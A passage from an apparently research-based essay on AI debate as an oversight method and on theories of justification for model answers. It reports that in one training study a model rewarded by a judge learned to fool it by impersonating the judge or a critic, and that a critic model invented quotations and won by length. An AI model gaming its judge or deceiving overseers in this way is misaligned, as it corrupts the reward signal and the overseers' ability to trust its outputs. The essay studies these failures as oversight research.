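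That establishes the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the metric. On mathematics, debate raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 by 15.5 points over consultancy, but its accuracy by only 2.5 points. Macro-F1 is well justified, because a judge that approved everything Opus 4.6 wrote would be right 61 per cent of the time and be useless. The gain in accuracy still shows how many more verdicts were right.

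### Whether rebuttals help

In the complexity argument for debate, each further exchange narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it by checking one step. The judges in these trials, however, did as well with the critic's first statement alone as with the full debate. In the three pairings that improved in the original tests, they reached the same verdict in both formats 94 to 99 per cent of the time. For the weakest Qwen pair on mathematics, the further exchanges lowered macro-F1 from 62.5 to 57.5.

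This is consistent with a judge that either adopts the critic's verdict or tests one concrete objection, since neither requires a reply. The problems may also be too short to need one. One counterexample is enough to show that a program is wrong, while a claim about a long research project might take several exchanges to settle.

Rebuttals look more useful when the debaters are optimised to win. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitates training by generating many solutions and favouring those the judge prefers. On programming problems and ARC-AGI-1, adding a critique raised the accuracy of the favoured solutions, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. Giving the proposer the same number of extra tokens to think with didn't match these gains. On proofs in Lean, a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and extra thinking did better than debate. The main tests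 used only 28 questions, so the differences between subjects are tentative.

### Training debaters to win

If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this without training the debaters. For each turn, a debater wrote up to 16 candidate arguments, and a model that didn't know the right answer picked the one most likely to persuade. As debaters became more persuasive, the side with the true answer gained more than the side with the false one, and the judges' accuracy rose. In consultancy, where the adviser has no opponent, the same selection helped advisers with false answers more, and accuracy fell. So persuasion favoured the truth because debaters faced an opponent and had verified quotations to draw on.

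In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), training debaters through self-play on the same reading test made judges more accurate. These debaters also had to argue for wrong answers half the time.

The training study by Kenton and colleagues instead tests whether the solutions themselves improve. The same model plays both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge, a smaller, fixed model, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share $r$ of votes in her favour, and Bob's is $1-r$. In the control, the judge sees Alice's solution without Bob's criticism.

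Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and by 60 per cent of the way through training nearly all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. Her peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 without, compared with 77.3 when the reward came from the answer key. Staying near the peak matters more than raising it by two points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

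Bob's behaviour is less reassuring. Some of his criticisms identified steps that Alice had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem. He conceded often at first but rarely by the end, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Adding a rebuttal from Alice helped the judge, and Alice's accuracy came close to what debate achieved with the stronger judge.

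The same paper describes concurrent training by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic raised accuracy but that making the critic more persuasive changed little. All three results suggest that a proposer improves when its answers will be checked for faults, even if some of the faults reported to the judge are invented. Debates with poor arguments can therefore still teach a model to give better answers.

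Another test by Kenton and colleagues bears on whether the truth is easier to defend. They gave Bob a fixed set of solutions and used the answer key to set his rewards. He learned to say accurately whether each solution was right, but when he had to persuade the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly. They tentatively attribute this to a stubborn or inconsistent judge. The judge's instructions may also have made persuasion harder, because the verdict concerned only the final answer. A judge who sees a real gap in the reasoning must still work out whether the answer is right, and this judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself.

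## Whether a procedure can justify an answer apart from the reasons it produces

A judge who defers to a reliable critic gets more answers right without checking the critic's reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether such a judge is justified in believing those answers, and the strong form of the claim about reasons depends on who is right. In that form, debate, critique and retrieval are valuable only because they give answers better support. The best argument for it runs:

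1. Only evidence that supports an answer can justify it.
2. A procedure is not itself evidence for the answer it returns.
3. So a procedure can add justification only by improving the evidence or the answer's relation to the evidence.

The phrase about the answer's relation to the evidence allows for basing, since a procedure could help without adding evidence if it led someone to believe the answer because of evidence they already had. The argument is about justification, so it also doesn't establish the strong claim, which is about value. A person who only wants as many right answers as possible would find an accurate procedure useful even if it justified nothing.

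### Evidence or a reliable process

The premise that only evidence justifies beliefs is called evidentialism. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. When a person consults a language model, the believer is usually that person, and their evidence includes the answer, the rationale and anything they know about the system.

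Reliabilists hold that a procedure can justify an answer apart from the reasons it produces. Alvin Goldman argued in *What is justified belief* (1979) that a belief's justification depends on whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. On a simple reliabilist view, someone who believes the result of a large and accurate vote is justified even if every rationale is nonsense and they have never heard of voting.

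Laurence BonJour's best-known objection is about a clairvoyant called Norman, whose power is completely reliable but who has no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. His power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is plainly unjustified. A user who believes everything a question-answering app returns, without having seen any test of it, is in much the same position, however reliable the app is.

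The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes several replies. One uses Amia Srinivasan's example of Nour, a British woman of Arab descent who leaves a dinner convinced that her polite host is racist. She is right, and she has unconsciously picked up real cues, but she can't say what he did. Srinivasan holds that Nour's belief is justified even though Nour, like Norman, can't defend her belief. Other philosophers require both reliability and something internal to the believer. In a survey of reliabilism, Beddor finds it promising to combine the theory with parts of evidentialism.

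Reliabilists also have to say which process they are assessing. Conee and Feldman raise this problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, and it has practical importance for language models. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a vote among five copies of Qwen was almost always right on arithmetic but only about half the time on formal logic. A voted answer to a logic question comes from both "voting" and "voting on logic questions", which have very different success rates.

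Evidentialists can answer most of the reliabilists' examples by arguing that knowledge of a procedure's reliability is itself evidence. A procedure such as a vote is not evidence in the narrow sense that it is an event rather than a statement. But if it is true that a method that gets 98 per cent of such questions right returned "South Africa", that fact makes the answer more probable. A user who knows this has a reason for the answer, even though the reason contains nothing about Tolkien. Evidentialists then face the generality problem too, since the user has to decide which track record applies to the question at hand.

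### Justification from the exchange itself

Evidence about reliability may not account for everything a good discussion contributes. In *Social epistemology for individuals like us*, O'Rourke-Friel (2025) argues that dialogue can justify a belief other than by providing evidence. She starts from the requirement that a theory of justification include everything about how well the believer's mind is working that helps explain why a true belief is no accident.

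She combines this with Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's psychological theory that human reasoning evolved for use in conversation. People reasoning alone mostly look for arguments for what they already believe. In a discussion, this bias leads people to divide the work. Each person builds the case for one side and attacks the other, so the group can be reliable even though none of its members is.

O'Rourke-Friel's example is a psychology laboratory deciding whether a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) should change how it reads its own data. One member, Tanja, stubbornly insists that it should. Her colleagues have to find better objections, and most of the group ends up justifiably believing that the meta-analysis doesn't matter. Tanja's biased reasoning helped the group reach that belief. O'Rourke-Friel concludes that the process that justifies each person's belief includes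 the other people's thinking and their exchange with one another.

She asks why adding up unreliable pieces of individual reasoning should give a reliable process. Voting partly answers this, since it can make a group far more accurate than its members. But it doesn't answer her other objection, that adding up would treat the laboratory as succeeding despite Tanja's bias, when the bias is part of why it succeeded.

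Her case against evidentialism compares two groups that reach the same true belief, based on the same evidence. One argues the question through properly, while the other falls into groupthink and is right by luck. She thinks that only members of the first group have justified beliefs, and since the evidence is the same, justification must depend on something besides evidence.

An evidentialist could say that the lucky group's lack of disagreement should have made it doubt its conclusion. O'Rourke-Friel replies that the other group succeeded because of its dialogue, and that evidence about the dialogue played no part. She also doubts that ordinary people ought to know that a lack of disagreement makes discussion unreliable.

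Another reply starts from Swinburne (2011), who in *Evidence* distinguishes justification at a time, which requires good grounds when the belief is held, from justification over time. An evidentialist could say that both groups are equally justified at the end, but that the lucky group is at fault for how it reached its belief. This seems at least as natural as her verdict. The two groups may also have slightly different evidence, because people who argued a question through usually remember that someone tried to refute them.

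Her argument applies to language models only if exchange makes them more reliable than they are on their own. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) cites some evidence that it does this for people, from work by Moshman and Geil in which groups did far better than individuals on a test of hypothesis checking. The evidence for models is much weaker, since debate rarely beats a vote that uses the same amount of computation. Where exchange does help, Mercier and Sperber explain the improvement by saying that people produce and test reasons, which is what the weak form of the claim would predict.

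The account also fits participants better than outsiders. An outsider who reads only the final answer of a debate between models is relying on something closer to testimony. O'Rourke-Friel acknowledges that someone could explain ordinary testimony by the listener's judgement of the speaker's reliability, and that explanation seems sufficient in this case.

### Reasons adopted under questioning

A procedure might also change which reasons a belief rests on. In *On Justifying and Being Justified*, Leite (2004) argues that people often settle what their reasons are in the course of giving and answering reasons, whereas most recent theories treat those reasons as settled before anyone asks about them. Someone who weighs the evidence and sincerely declares "I believe it because of this" usually makes that their reason by saying so. This commits them to giving up the belief or finding better grounds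 if the reason proves inadequate.

A person who is rationalising may sincerely offer reasons that don't explain why they hold a belief. People can also hold a belief for a reason they haven't declared. For example, someone who sees footprints in the snow and remarks that a walker has been there may not mention the footprints, but would cite them if asked. But Leite thinks that if a person could never cite a reason, even with no special obstacle such as exhaustion or amnesia, they don't hold the belief for that reason.

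On this view, being justified in a belief ordinarily means being able to justify it, which includes answering objections. The reasons must actually support the belief, and the facts determine which objections matter, so convincing a confused audience isn't enough. The defence needn't be eloquent. A mechanic, for example, can justify a diagnosis by tapping a fuel pump and telling the customer to listen.

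Leite's account doesn't refute the argument for the strong claim, because a discussion that leads someone to adopt good reasons improves their belief's relation to the evidence. But on his account, the discussion does more than deliver facts. A model may not be able to take part in a discussion in the same way. If it states a reason, concedes that the reason is false and keeps its answer without finding another reason, it hasn't acted on the commitment that Leite describes. He was writing about adult human beings, so applying his account to models extends it.

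### Five flawed arguments for one answer

Five copies of a model might independently answer "South Africa" to the Tolkien question, with each naming a different wrong birthplace in its rationale: Cape Town, Durban, Johannesburg, Pretoria and Kimberley. None of the rationales would support the answer, because each has a false premise, but the copies' agreement would still be evidence for it.

To put a number on it, treat the question as a choice between South Africa and the United Kingdom with even odds at the start, and let each copy be right 60 per cent of the time whichever answer is true. Five independent votes for South Africa multiply the odds by

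$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^5 \approx 7.6,$$

which raises the probability to 88 per cent. If the copies all drew on a single association from their training, the five votes are worth only one, and the probability is 60 per cent.

A user who sees the mistakes in the rationales should normally lower this estimate. In the jury study of competition mathematics, solutions with reported defects were right much less often than the others. But the pattern of mistakes also matters. Five different cities in one country look like details invented to fit an answer that the model already associated with Tolkien. If so, the answer didn't depend on any of them, and the mistakes are only weak evidence against it. If all five copies had named Cape Town, the answer might have rested on one shared error, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence for it.

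Reliabilists and evidentialists can both say that a user may be justified in believing the answer that won the vote. They disagree about a user who doesn't know there was a vote. This user has only the answer and perhaps one bad rationale, so an evidentialist would call the belief unjustified, while a simple reliabilist would judge it only by how often such votes are right.

The strong claim is therefore false if "support" means support from the rationales that models write. Its defender can count agreement among answers as a reason too, but then majority voting, which discards every rationale, also works by improving the reasons, as does any other procedure with a known good record. The claim is then compatible with almost any experimental result.

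### An argument that survives attack

If strong critics attack the rationale "Bloemfontein, so South Africa" and all their objections fail, the rationale stays word for word the same. Its premises are no truer and its steps no sounder, so it gives the answer no more support than before. But a user who saw the objections fail has more reason to trust the answer.

Let $p$ be the user's initial probability that the argument is sound. Let $d$ be the chance that a critic defeats an unsound argument, and $f$ the chance that a misleading objection defeats a sound one. If the argument survives one critic,

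$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{survives}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, the probability rises from 70 to 84 per cent. Surviving a second, independent critic of the same quality raises it to 92 per cent. If critics defeat unsound arguments only 10 per cent of the time, as often as they defeat sound ones, the probability stays at 70 per cent however many critics the argument survives. Obfuscated arguments pose this problem because nobody can find their flaws. Repeated checks by one model also raise the probability less than the formula suggests, because a model that misses a flaw once may well miss it every time.

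The new evidence is about the argument, not Tolkien, so it belongs in the user's reasons rather than in the rationale. An evidentialist can easily accept this, because the user's evidence has improved. Leite's account describes the case differently. He compares justifying a belief to achieving checkmate rather than reporting a win. Answering the objections establishes a right to the belief, and it can also show that the believer had that right all along. In practice, most successful defences change the argument, since a good reply usually adds a missing premise.

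### Whether a model's answer has a basis

A user may be justified in accepting a model's answer even if the model has no good reason for it. Hila argues that language models can be reliable without having reflective justification, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded. On this view, a model passes on information that people have already justified. It has at most what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process without any understanding of why the process works.

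The description of models as transmitters looks less convincing than it did in 2024. DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote new proofs, found real flaws in its own failed attempts and satisfied expert graders. Hila could answer that checking proofs reliably isn't the same as having access to one's own reasons. But the better a system is at finding and repairing faults in its arguments, the less that distinction matters to a user who can read the proof.

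Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, makes the stronger claim that models' outputs systematically lack proper basing. He had a model make changes intended to improve a computer system and explain each one, then checked whether the change helped and whether the measurements fitted the explanation. The two tasks were choosing settings for a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, and tuning the training of a neural network.

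| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler run, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2 per cent. In a training run, the model correctly diagnosed unstable learning, but its remedy raised the error on test data from 0.77 to 1.17.

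These results show that correct explanations and successful actions can occur without each other, but they don't show that the actions weren't based on the reasons given. An action can be based on a false reason. The model may have chosen the compiler setting because it expected fewer cache misses, and been lucky. Likewise, a doctor whose treatment fails may have chosen it because of a correct diagnosis.

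Chacón Sartori tested only two tasks, and he estimates the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 points. He also uses "basing" for the link between an explanation and an action, whereas the philosophical debate mostly concerns the link between a reason and a belief. Experiments that alter a model's reasoning before it answers provide better evidence. In these experiments, the answer depends on the stated reasons in some cases but not in others, and this varies with the model and the task. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that models' answers lack a basis.

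### Relying on an answer and understanding it

A user might want a reliable answer or an understanding of why it is true, and Hila illustrates the difference with a mathematical proof. One person accepts that transfinite numbers exist because mathematicians have a reliable proof. Another follows the proof and sees why its axioms lead to that conclusion. Both hold the same true belief, but in Hila's view only the second person can justify it.

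Nobody can understand the grounds for everything they believe. Commuters trust bridges built to engineering standards they couldn't explain, and engineers use equations that others derived. Hila argues that depending on others in this way works only if people apply the highest standards in their own field and keep checking the sources they rely on elsewhere. The worry is that reliable models weaken the incentive to do either, because people have little reason to work through the arguments for answers that are usually right.

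Which procedure is better can depend on whether its users check the reasons it gives. Suppose one procedure gets 98 of 100 answers right but gives no usable reasons, and another gets 90 right and offers a proof for every answer. Someone who accepts every answer will make two mistakes with the first procedure and ten with the second. Someone who can check every proof will make no mistakes with the second, because they will accept the 90 right answers and set the other ten aside, but they can't find the two errors in the first procedure's answers.

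The strong claim is false for a user who only relies on answers, because accuracy and a known record are enough to make a procedure worth using. It is nearly true for a user who has to check or understand an answer, since a procedure then helps mainly by providing true reasons that the user can follow. But a vote, which gives no insight into a mathematical problem, can still make a proof easier to find by indicating the likely answer.

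The weak form of the claim concerns the source of lasting gains beyond what voting provides. It doesn't depend on which theory of justification is right, so evidentialists and reliabilists can accept the same experiments as tests of it.
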